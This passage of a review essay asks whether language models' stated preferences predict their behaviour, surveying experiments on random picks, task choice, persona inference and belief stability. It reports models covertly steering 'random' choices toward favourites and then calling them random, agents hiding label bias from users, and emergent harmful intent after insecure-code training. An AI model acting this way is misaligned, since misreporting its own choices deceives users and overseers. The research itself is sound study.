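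The relationship between a model's rankings and its refusals is still a correlation. A model might rank a controversial organisation low and also refuse because of caution learned in post-training, without the ranking causing the refusal. The rankings can help forecast refusals either way, but a developer who hoped to change one by changing the other would need to know whether the link is causal.

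### Picks that should have been random

A sharper test gives models a task in which their preferences should play no role. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities, such as hikes, hunting trips and nightclubs, from 0 to 100. In a new conversation, a user described a group of friends who couldn't agree on a plan and asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. The prompt included the instruction "Don't factor in any preferences, just random." If a model follows that instruction, its ratings should not predict its picks.

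GPT-5.5's ratings predicted its choices well. Across the 100 activities, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. It fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the time to a millionth of a second, and to 0.14 when it could flip a virtual coin. "Heads" has an obvious meaning when two options are numbered, but a clock reading needs a rule, such as taking the first option if the last digit is even. Models often settled on the rule only after seeing the time, so they could choose one that gave the option they preferred. In one pair of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 applied different rules to the clock reading and chose a climb up Mount Baldy both times. It had rated the climb at 73 and the alternative, bottle service at a nightclub, at 20.5.

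The correlation shows how regularly the picks followed the ratings, which is different from how lopsided they were. For that, Betley and colleagues split the picks into fair ones and ones that always go to the favourite. If p is the share of picks that went to the activity with the higher rating, then

share of biased picks = 2 × (p − 0.5)

so a favourite that won 75% of the time would imply that half of the picks were biased.

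Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did not show the bias at their highest reasoning setting, and more reasoning generally went with less bias. The ratings may measure something other than the model's own liking, such as what would be good for the user. Betley and colleagues collected separate scores for the user's welfare and found that the models' preferences usually explained the picks better than these scores did, particularly for controversial activities. But the two sets of scores were highly correlated, and the researchers do not rule out the alternative explanation.

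### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues went a step further by making models carry out what they chose. Their 20 models, from ten companies, ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each named its choice on the first line of its response and then began the work. There were three experiments:

- **Length:** a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of one task, for instance converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Half of the task types were tedious and half were creative, such as writing metaphors.
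- **Questions:** a model chose which of two questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora.
- **Professional work:** a model chose between two tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. To save money the researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens, without the model knowing in advance.

The most and least popular types of question were typically over 600 Elo points apart, which means that a model would choose the most popular type over the least popular 97% of the time. Explanations of concepts were popular, while requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements were unpopular with every model. The table converts the effects of four features of a question into the probability that a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question. An Elo difference of E gives a probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−E/400)).

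| Feature of the question | Elo effect | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the third result covert sycophancy, meaning that these models avoid conversations in which older models flattered the user. That interpretation may be too strong, because questions with unwelcome answers are often about the user's own failings or relationships, and a model may have learned that such questions are hard to answer well. The models also assigned these labels themselves and agreed with each other only moderately.

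The researchers also let models write whatever they liked, then wrote 20 "leisure" questions that would produce similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these to any question from real people, often by hundreds of points. Of 400 free essays, 84% were contemplative in tone, and memory and attention were among the favourite themes. The preference may partly reflect style rather than subject, because the leisure questions were synthetic, the others came from the public, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions.

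In the length experiment, models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among the nine that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83). Wang and colleagues describe this as aversion to tedium and argue that nobody would have trained it deliberately, since customers want tedious work done. The models may instead be avoiding mistakes, because a list of 160 conversions has 160 answers that can be checked, while a list of metaphors has none.

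The position of the options also affected the models' choices. Some models favored one position so strongly that they would choose it in at least 76% of otherwise even choices. The Elo scores correct for this bias, but the counts of preference cycles do not. Across all models, the more capable ones produced fewer cycles. When the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, this trend weakened for questions (from −0.67 to −0.60) and was no longer distinguishable from zero for professional tasks.

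Requiring the model to perform the task it chooses is a method taken from experiments with people, who have a reason to choose honestly if they must live with the result. Whether that reason applies to a model is debatable. The model names its choice in its first line, which it produces by the same process as any stated preference, except that it has been told the work will follow. If the model loses nothing by doing the work, the instruction gives it no added reason to choose honestly. Running the same pairs with and without the instruction would show whether it changes the choices. The three experiments measured only choices, so they show that models select tasks in an orderly way, but not whether a questionnaire about those tasks would have predicted the selections.

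### Working for a preferred outcome

People usually work harder for something they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Zhou and Ackerman, tested for the same effect in seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. These models' fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The ranked outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among particular nationalities, religions or animal species.

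The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The two prompts for each task differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the prompts. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the judges could detect better work.

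| Work produced with | Compared with | Comparisons won, ties excluded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome | A low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| A high-ranked outcome | An ordinary good cause | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| The role of a "world-class" writer | The role of a "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Direct exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
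| A harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering models an outcome they preferred made almost no difference to their work. Exhortation made failure reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. The effect did not grow when the gap in utility was larger or when the models could reason before writing essays. Models did no better work for a cause that would save 1,000 lives than for no cause.

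The average across models is precise enough to be informative. At the top of its confidence interval, a preferred outcome would win 3.6 percentage points more than half of the comparisons, about a seventh of the effect of exhortation. The results for single models are much less precise, because each model produced only about 300 pairs per task. After correction for the number of tests, an effect had to reach roughly nine points to be statistically significant, so the experiment could miss a model working slightly harder for its favourite causes.

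Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not act as incentives. Their results support this for the tasks they tested, but there are several possible explanations. The models may not care about the outcomes, or they may care but treat the sponsor as fictional. Post-training may also have taught them to do good work regardless of who benefits, which would hide a preference without removing it. Slama and colleagues suggest this last explanation for the small effects they found in their own study.

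Harmful causes made the models' work worse, so the models were not simply ignoring the sponsor. They may have been reacting to an unpleasant subject in the prompt rather than to a consequence they expected. Either way, a shared aversion affected their work, and the null result concerns finer preferences for one nationality or policy over another. These preferences may be weak, as GPT-4o's shift to "No preference" between nationalities suggests. But weak preferences can't explain why the work was no better with 1,000 lives at stake than with nothing at stake, since a model would hardly be indifferent between those.

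Slama and colleagues found a similar result with a different measure. The models they tested answered 9,427 reading questions, each with the promise that a correct answer would help a user win money for a named entity. Two models did better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no relationship. Even in the clearest case, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. Longer tasks involving web research and computer security showed no significant effect, but with ten entities and five attempts at each task, the study could have missed a small one.

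One hint in the other direction comes from an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The recipient benefits directly from the transfer, whereas in a writing competition the benefit depends on a sponsor's later decision. If the result holds up, it would suggest that a preference influences an action more easily when the action directly benefits the favoured party.

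That would also fit the orderly choices that Wang and colleagues found. When a model chooses between two questions, it is choosing the text it will write next, but when it writes for a sponsor, it already has its assignment, and the preferred outcome lies in an imaginary future.

### Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

An action depends on more than what the agent values. A model that keeps its money in a game may be selfish, or may expect its partner to cheat, or may have misjudged the payoffs. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to estimate these influences together. They assumed that a model values the result of a game according to

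U = m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + e × E

where X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e set the importance of money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of concern that goes to the partner.

Suppose, for example, that each token a player contributes in one round of a game returns 0.6 to that player and gives 0.8 to the other. A model then loses 0.4 for each token it contributes, and its partner gains 0.8. If only money matters, and the model gives weight a to its partner's payoff and 1 − a to its own, it should contribute when 0.8a is larger than 0.4(1 − a), or when a is above one third. A model with a = 0.5 that kept its tokens would look selfish to an observer who assumed perfect reasoning. Abels and colleagues therefore also estimated how consistently each model picks the better action, how far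 it plans ahead, how often it repeats its last move and how often it acts at random.

Abels and colleagues gave three open models of about 30 billion parameters 15 choice tasks that measure altruism, concern for equality and concern for the environment. Ten of the tasks came from earlier research, and the team designed the other five. The same models then played three games about contributing to a common good, preventing a shared loss and managing a limited resource. Preferences estimated from the choice tasks did not consistently predict how the models played the games. Estimates from one game had some predictive value for the others.

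So a preference can carry over between situations, at least when they are similar. All three games involved one partner, a few rounds and a choice from 0 to 10, so some of what carried over may be a habit of play rather than a value. In most conditions the prompt also assigned the model its priorities. The failure to predict the model's behavior is therefore more relevant to a user who instructs an agent to protect the environment than to someone interested in the model's unprompted views.

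Outside games, too, a model's decisions depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient once the probability of illness passes 20%. At that threshold, the expected harm from each possible mistake is equal, so 0.2 × (harm of missing an illness) = 0.8 × (harm of needless treatment), and the model's choices imply that a missed illness is four times as bad. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues use this reasoning. They ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then calculate which values for these harms would best explain the decisions. If a model said both mistakes were equally serious but recommended treatment at 20%, its stated view would conflict with its decisions. Without the model's probabilities, a researcher could mistake a high estimate of the chance of illness for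 a strong preference for avoiding missed illnesses.

### Models' descriptions of their own behaviour

Instead of inferring behaviour from values, one could ask a model directly what it would do, and models can learn to answer such questions well. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues, trained models to predict features of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. These models predicted their own responses more accurately than other models trained on the same data, which suggests that they drew on something besides that data. Their confidence matched how often they were right, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too.

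Those older models had been trained in the skill. Without such training, current models often give misleading accounts of what they have just done. GPT-5.5 and others mostly described their choices of leisure activities as random, although the choices followed their ratings. In the experiments by Slama and colleagues, the reasons models gave for refusing changed with the entity involved. Three of the five models explained nearly every refusal about their favourite entities by calling the donation a personal decision, but gave that reason for only 51% to 61% of refusals about the entities they liked least. In the reading test, one model objected to "cheating" more often when a low-ranked entity stood to gain, although the competition had the same rules for every entity.

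Betley and colleagues found similar omissions when they asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all the answers, but the file credited them at random to four models. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 picked the answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. The agents' ratings of the models' capabilities did not explain such preferences, so asking the agents for their opinion of the models would not have exposed the problem. The agents never mentioned the labels in their messages to the user, in 250 runs per agent on each of two sets of questions.

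Asking for a fair assessment removed the bias in the Claude agent but not in the GPT-5.4 agent. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers, so they never saw the labels, removed it in both.

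## Why some answers shift and others hold

An explanation of models' stated views has to account for both answers that shift and answers that hold. Putting a model's name beside a mathematical proof changed which proof a coding agent picked. But when Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "No preference" between two lives, it gave that answer every time, regardless of which countries the two people came from.

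Researchers have offered four explanations. The first, speaker inference, is that a model infers from the prompt what sort of person would write the next words, and answers as that person would. The second, the weak-lean explanation, is that small cues decide an answer only when the model hardly favours either side. Third, models may copy patterns in how people answer. Fourth, post-training may have given the assistant settled answers on some subjects, a habit of neutrality on others, and neither on the rest. Much of the evidence fits more than one explanation, so distinguishing them requires comparing what each predicts.

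### Guessing who is speaking

A base model has to predict text by many different writers. Sentences by the same writer have something in common, so inferring who is writing makes the next sentence easier to predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because the person and the situation together predict the behaviour.

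*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model which predicts text well comes to represent something like the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions who never settles on an object. Each answer fits the earlier ones, but the chatbot may name a different object if the last turn is replayed, because several still fit. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač et al., 2023) found that models' answers to value questionnaires changed with the context even when the context didn't obviously imply any values.

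The idea has a simple mathematical form:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over speakers s of P(s | prompt) × P(answer | s, prompt)

Suppose only two speakers are possible. One answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the prompt fits both equally well, the model answers "yes" 50% of the time. Now suppose the question is reworded with a phrase that is three times as common in prompts the second speaker would answer as in prompts the first would answer. The odds between the speakers become 1 to 3, and "yes" falls to 30%, although the question means the same thing.

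If post-training has already made the first speaker 99 times as likely as the second, the same phrase lowers "yes" only from 89% to 88%. Speaker inference therefore predicts that wording should have little effect once a model has a firmly established assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of models playing many characters and found that the main dimension along which the characters differed lined up with the difference between the default assistant and the rest. This is some evidence that the assistant character stands out inside post-trained models. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) likewise argues that some possible speakers are favored from the start.

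*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, further training on an answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests have gone on to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code. The rule explains the difference, since a programmer who adds a security hole unasked may well be malicious, while one who adds it on request is following instructions. The result is strong evidence for the rule because the training answers stayed the same and only their implications about the speaker changed.

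Training a model on descriptions of an assistant's behavior can also change how the model behaves. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin answering in German.

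Some of their other examples are weaker. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and filled in the start of its reasoning with a mention of a secret goal. The model then wrote that its secret goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. This shows that the model had learned how such stories go, but it is poor evidence about what determines its answers to ordinary questions.

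Assigning a persona to a model affects what it writes. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) trained a classifier on 145,090 posts and comments by simulated users. The classifier picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, compared with 2.3% by chance. It may have relied more on the personas' favourite subjects than on their opinions, so this result doesn't show how consistent a persona's views are.

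Speaker inference has difficulty explaining the effects of option order. Swapping "yes" and "no" in a list gives almost no information about who is speaking, yet it can change answers more than a paraphrase does. The account can also explain almost any changed answer after the fact by assuming that the speaker changed. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is often difficult to judge whether a behaviour counts as evidence for the account. It is testable only if the speaker is specified before anyone sees the answer.

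The forum post *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs* objects to the view that a model is only narrowing down a fixed set of personalities. People also learn who they are partly by inferring it from their past behaviour, but they can reflect on what they find. If models increasingly do the same, their answers may depend on conclusions about themselves that no speaker in the training text ever reached.

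### When small cues decide

The weak-lean explanation applies even without a speaker. In the earlier log-odds example, the same rewording reversed a small lean and barely changed a large one. Any cue could have that effect, including one that carries no information.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested how the strength of a preference affects choices between two investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, and the model replied with a single letter. For seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they could read the log-odds of the two letters directly. They showed each pair of investments twice, swapping their positions the second time. If the model picked the same position both times, and therefore a different investment, they counted the choice as decided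 by position.

| Choice | Average lean (log-odds, without the position effect) | Decided by position |
|---|---|---|
| One investment has a higher return and lower risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 4.2 | 14% |
| The two have equal value on a fitted utility scale | 1.8 | 42% |

Each row covers 1,260 pairs. The share ranged from 4.4% in Gemma 4 31B to 20.0% in Qwen 3 8B for the trade-offs, and from 26.7% to 58.9% for the near-ties.

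The zero in the top row is the most informative result because nothing in the design guaranteed it. The result for near-ties is partly circular, since Buchanan and Foster chose investments that a fitted scale valued equally, which made it likely that something other than value would decide many of these choices. The 42% should also be compared with a baseline of 50%, because a chooser who flipped a coin each time would pick the same position in half of the pairs. The measure therefore can't distinguish a steady pull towards one position from erratic reactions to the layout.

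The utility scale behind these tests was

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the model's aversion to risk. Take a cautious investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one with 12% and 30%. With the β estimated for Gemma 4, about 0.0045, they score 4.4 and 7.3, so the riskier one wins. With the 0.0114 estimated for Ministral 3 8B, they score 3.6 and 0.1, and the cautious one wins.

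Rewording the prompt sometimes changed β, the measure of a model's attitude to risk. Across three versions of the prompt, Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, while Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091. Gemma 4 also had the strongest preferences of the models tested and Llama the weakest, with Gemma 4's log-odds responding about forty times as strongly to differences in utility. In the other models, stronger preferences were only loosely associated with a more stable β.

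The simplest version of the weak-lean explanation, in which a cue adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, does not fit the data. Qwen 3 14B's pull towards the first option averaged about 1.4 when Buchanan and Foster estimated its preferences. When both options were the same investment, the figures imply an average pull of more than 7, which gives one letter a probability of about 99.9%. A pull that large would outweigh many real preferences if it applied to every choice. The cue apparently had more influence when the model had less else to base its choice on.

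Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. In Gemma 4, these odds changed by a factor of about 15 on average, even after correcting for position. A fixed preference for one position cannot produce this effect. The ranking seldom reversed, because Gemma 4 leaned so strongly towards one of the original two.

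When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the position effect grew in all four, rising from 0.17 to 2.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. The models' leans also became stronger, but by a smaller factor. A model that reasons therefore does not necessarily have a more settled view, although larger models trained specifically to reason may behave differently.

None of these choices was a question of opinion, but results on opinions show a similar pattern. Commercial models repeated their verdicts on moral stories that human judges had largely agreed on, and open models were more consistent on factual questions than on subjective ones. To test the explanation on opinions, researchers would have to measure each model's lean with one set of prompts, then use it to predict which answers change under another set. Otherwise, they could explain any reversal afterward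 by saying the lean must have been weak.

### Copying what people do

Models learn from human text, and people's choices have regular patterns, including irrational ones. If models copy those patterns, their answers should change in the same direction as people's, even when people have no good reason to change theirs.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy people's preferences. They told the models about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and described people who preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. When the fixed sum was 10, the currency that people favoured changed the choice in 37.5% of sessions. This fell to 17.0% when the fixed sum was 5, where following people's preference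 meant giving up half the lottery's value.

In another version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice is not evidence of a taste for Tenits, since 12 is more than 11. The models followed the chosen currency about as much as before, and GPT-4o inferred a preference for it in its written answers in every session. The prompt's wording encouraged this mistake, because it also included the statement that people "tend to treat them differently".

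Another experiment examined loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The coefficient λ measures it, with 1 meaning equal weight and 2 meaning losses count double. Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models about an invented study in which people either avoided or accepted coin tosses that could win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7, then offered the models the same tosses.

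| People in the description | GPT-4o's λ | Qwen's λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 who avoided losses | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 who avoided losses | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 who sought gains | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 who sought gains | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The size of the study made almost no difference, although a study of 43 people is much weaker evidence about human behaviour than one of 10,583. These are exactly the results a model would give if it copied the described pattern, whereas a model that weighed the study as evidence should have been more cautious about the small sample.

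Copying also seems to depend on how strongly the model already prefers one option. The description changed GPT-4o's choices more when the possible loss was $5 than when it was $6, which makes the toss exactly fair. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that copying is strongest near a model's own point of indifference. This explanation fits the result only roughly, because GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 without any description puts that point at a loss of about $5.50, halfway between the two. It better fits a follow-up in which GPT-4o decided on all the tosses together, where the description affected its answers only when the gain and the loss were equal.

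The same study found that scientific papers about loss aversion could make models more loss-averse. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read an abstract that estimated people's λ at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read one that estimated it at 1.07. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using *only* the information provided, so GPT-4o may have applied the paper's figure to its choices because it was instructed to. The comparison of sample sizes is therefore better evidence of copying.

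All of these experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they show only that a model may imitate people it has just read about. There is weaker evidence that its ordinary answers imitate people in its training data. Base models' survey answers did not resemble real respondents' once option order was averaged out, and post-training appears to make models' behaviour less like people's. Copying is therefore a more convincing explanation for what a model says after reading about people in a conversation than for its default views.

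### Developers' rules about opinions

Developers also try to decide which subjects their assistants should have views about. Anthropic sets out its intentions for Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses in training. In a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and to "generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do.

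That passage leaves open how a model should respond when someone asks for its opinion directly. Anthropic has also described character traits that it has trained into models since early 2024. One is to avoid strong partisan stances on issues that the model believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement. This goes further than avoiding unsolicited opinions, but the model must judge which issues qualify, and that judgement could change with the wording of a question.

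OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In its 2025 editions, OpenAI asked the assistant to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions on a disputed question fairly, and give them attention in proportion to how widely accepted and well supported they are. Both companies' approaches lead to balanced answers on contested politics, but for different reasons. Anthropic's comparison with a professional suggests discretion about opinions, while OpenAI's standard concerns how to present the subject.

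If such rules take hold in training, a model's consistency should vary by subject. Its answers should be stable where post-training has taught it to take a definite position or to stay neutral, and cues should influence them more elsewhere. The answer format should matter too, because a model with a habit of neutrality can give a neutral answer only when the format allows one. GPT-4o's answers about whose life to save fit this prediction, since its preferences between countries disappeared once the scale had a neutral option. Claude Opus 4.7's frequent midpoint answers and refusals in surveys also look like a trained habit.

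A published rule is only evidence of what a company wanted. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution, and Vasilyev's results from Claude Opus 5 changed on several days when Anthropic's published instructions did not. A model with almost no lean could also answer "No preference" without a rule. To attribute a stable answer to post-training, researchers need to compare the model before and after it, or train two versions on different rules.

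### Gaps and conflicts in the rules

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* appears to quote a passage in which Anthropic says it expects its constitution to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in certain cases. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, and says that these should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. Two general principles can still conflict in a particular case. For example, when a user asks for honest feedback on a novel they wrote while grieving, an honest answer may differ from a kind one.

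In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated scenarios in which a model could not fully satisfy two reasonable principles at once, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A scoring system rated how strongly each response favoured either principle. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, and strong divergence predicted problems in the written specifications, such as contradictions and ambiguous passages.

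Companies give their models different rules, so disagreement between a Claude model and a GPT model doesn't by itself show a gap in those rules. Each model could be following a clear instruction. Comparing models that share one specification avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues compared OpenAI's models and found that scenarios on which they disagreed were several times as likely to produce frequent violations of OpenAI's specification.

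The scenarios that divide models may simply be difficult ones. Asking each question in several wordings would help explain the disagreement. It would suggest that training had settled the question differently in each model if each kept its own answer, and that training had left the question open if each model's answers varied. An average over twelve models can look equally divided in both cases.

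### Training as a test of cause

Comparing prompts can show which cues affect a model's answers, but not why the model leans toward particular views. Training experiments can address that by changing the model and keeping the questions the same.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained six copies of each of ten open models on short replies to everyday events such as a late bus. Each copy trained on about 343 replies written from one of six beliefs about oneself (being worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable). The training asked only for immediate reactions. The test also covered topics such as how the model would cope, what it would remember and how it would explain an event. For each test item, the model chose among six replies, one for each belief.

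Training on a few hundred consistent examples replaced a changeable answer with a fairly persistent one. Before training, no belief dominated the models' choices, and in six of the ten models the most common belief changed with the system prompt (the instructions placed ahead of the conversation). After training, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41% on kinds of question the training had not covered. With a standard assistant prompt or no system prompt, 44% to 88% of that increase remained.

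Several details favour speaker inference. Negative beliefs did not all rise together, as they would if the models had only learned a gloomy tone. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the training replies, replies expressing a different belief weakened the effect more than neutral ones did, as contradictory evidence about a speaker should. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions appeared as the model's own replies and 16.5 when they appeared as the thoughts of a man called Sam.

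The training included no factual questions, but it also changed how the models answered them. On questions that both copies could answer correctly, the "incapable" copy chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one, so the copies differed in willingness to answer rather than in knowledge. Wu and colleagues had predicted this effect before testing, which makes it stronger evidence for their theory than if they had explained it afterwards. Most of their 17 behavioural measures fit the theory less well, and conformity did not change at all.

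Other results fit speaker inference less well. The copies' judgements of other people also changed, even of Jordan, whom the training never mentioned. Someone who feels incapable need not think Jordan is incapable too. The shift was also largely independent of the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted each reply's likelihood after a neutral opening, only 6.1 points of the effect remained in Llama 3.1 8B, and that remainder did not single out the belief the copy had been trained on. The models may have partly learned a general preference for certain kinds of statement.

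Models' internal activity suggests a possible mechanism. Anthropic has identified patterns of this activity, which it calls persona vectors, that control character traits. Wu and colleagues found a comparable direction for each belief. Adding that direction to an untrained model reproduced, at best, 30% to 60% of the change from training. A single internal change can therefore shift answers to many questions together, as speaker inference would predict.

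Buchanan and Foster found that training a model to have a preference does not ensure that it expresses that preference consistently. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to be almost indifferent to risk, with a target β of 0.0001. They also scored the effect of irrelevant changes from 0 to 1, where 1 means no effect on the odds. Before training, the model scored 0.84 when the two options were the same investment and 0.92 when a worse third option was added. An early version of the training taught the preference but lowered these scores to 0.61 and 0.36. A later version, which penalised these effects directly, raised the scores to 0.99 and 0.95 and still produced a β of 0.000087.

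Teaching a model what to prefer thus did not make it ignore irrelevant cues. The first drop may be partly due to stronger leans, because the same proportional disturbance changes the odds more when a lean is stronger. The later version also used more training examples and more passes over them, so the penalties may explain only part of the improvement.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained for consistency more generally in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They took Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer to a plain prompt, then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contained an irrelevant cue, such as a user's leading suggestion. In a second method, they trained the model's internal activity, instead of its text, to match its activity on the plain prompt. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching the text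 worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

This training used only the model's own answers and supplied no new facts or values. Its success suggests that the model often had a usable answer that the cue had overridden. However, the tests mainly concerned facts and harmful requests, where the answer to the plain prompt is often right. On a question of opinion where the possible answers are almost equally likely, the same method would preserve whichever one the plain prompt happened to produce. The model would become consistent, but this would be poor evidence that it had strongly favoured that answer before training.

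### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the explanations are compatible. Post-training could make one speaker far more likely than the others, which would produce strong leans on subjects where that speaker has a definite position. Cues would then decide the remaining questions, and a description of other people's choices could be one such cue. The disagreement is over which process accounts for a particular change. Four tests would help to settle that:

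| Test | One possible result | Another possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword many unrelated questions in one political group's vocabulary | Answers move together towards that group's views, as speaker inference predicts | Only weakly held answers change, in no common direction, as weak leans predict |
| Describe the choices of people very unlike the assistant | The model follows them anyway, which suggests copying | It follows only people who resemble the assistant, which suggests speaker inference |
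| Remove the neutral option and vary the order of the rest | The choice changes with the order, so the neutral answer probably reflected a weak lean | The choice stays the same, so a rule of neutrality may have hidden a lean |
| Repeat the questions on which companies' models disagree | Each model keeps its own answer, so training probably gave them different characters | Each model wavers, so training probably left a gap |

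Some existing results are relevant to the vocabulary test. Models drifted towards the slant of long texts they had read, which favours speaker inference over a collection of unrelated tipping points. However, reading a long text is a much stronger intervention than changing a phrase, and the texts contained arguments as well as vocabulary.

A fair version of the test would first measure the model's lean on each question, then compare questions with leans of similar size. It would also include a change with no political content, such as reordering the options, to measure how often answers reverse without any information about the speaker. If political vocabulary caused no more reversals than this change did, and those reversals had no consistent direction, speaker inference would not help explain those answers.

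## Whether a model holds the view it states

Even a full explanation of why a model's answers shift would leave open whether the model holds the views it states. A sceptic can argue from the shifts alone that it doesn't:

1. Holding a view on a question requires stable answers to it.
2. Language models' answers are not stable.
3. So language models hold no views.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but both premises are too broad. A narrower version of the argument works for many questions.

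### Are the answers unstable?

Models differ in how consistently they answer. When Wightman and colleagues repeated survey questions, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its answers far less often than DeepSeek V4 did. Inconsistency can show at most that a model has no view on the questions where its answers vary. To show that it has no views at all, a sceptic would have to show that even its firmest answers change.

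Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models would abandon five propositions that almost nobody doubts, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each conversation opened with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then pressed the model to accept the statement without offering any evidence for it. In some conversations, they got the model to agree that it and the researchers were partners who needed shared beliefs, then made denying evolution a condition of the partnership. In others, they got it to concede that its convictions were only statistical outputs of its training data, then argued that it therefore couldn't be sure about the Moon landings.

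In some conversations across the models and propositions, the model either endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 even wrote that the Earth is flat. Some newer models held out longer and resisted tactics that had worked on the older ones.

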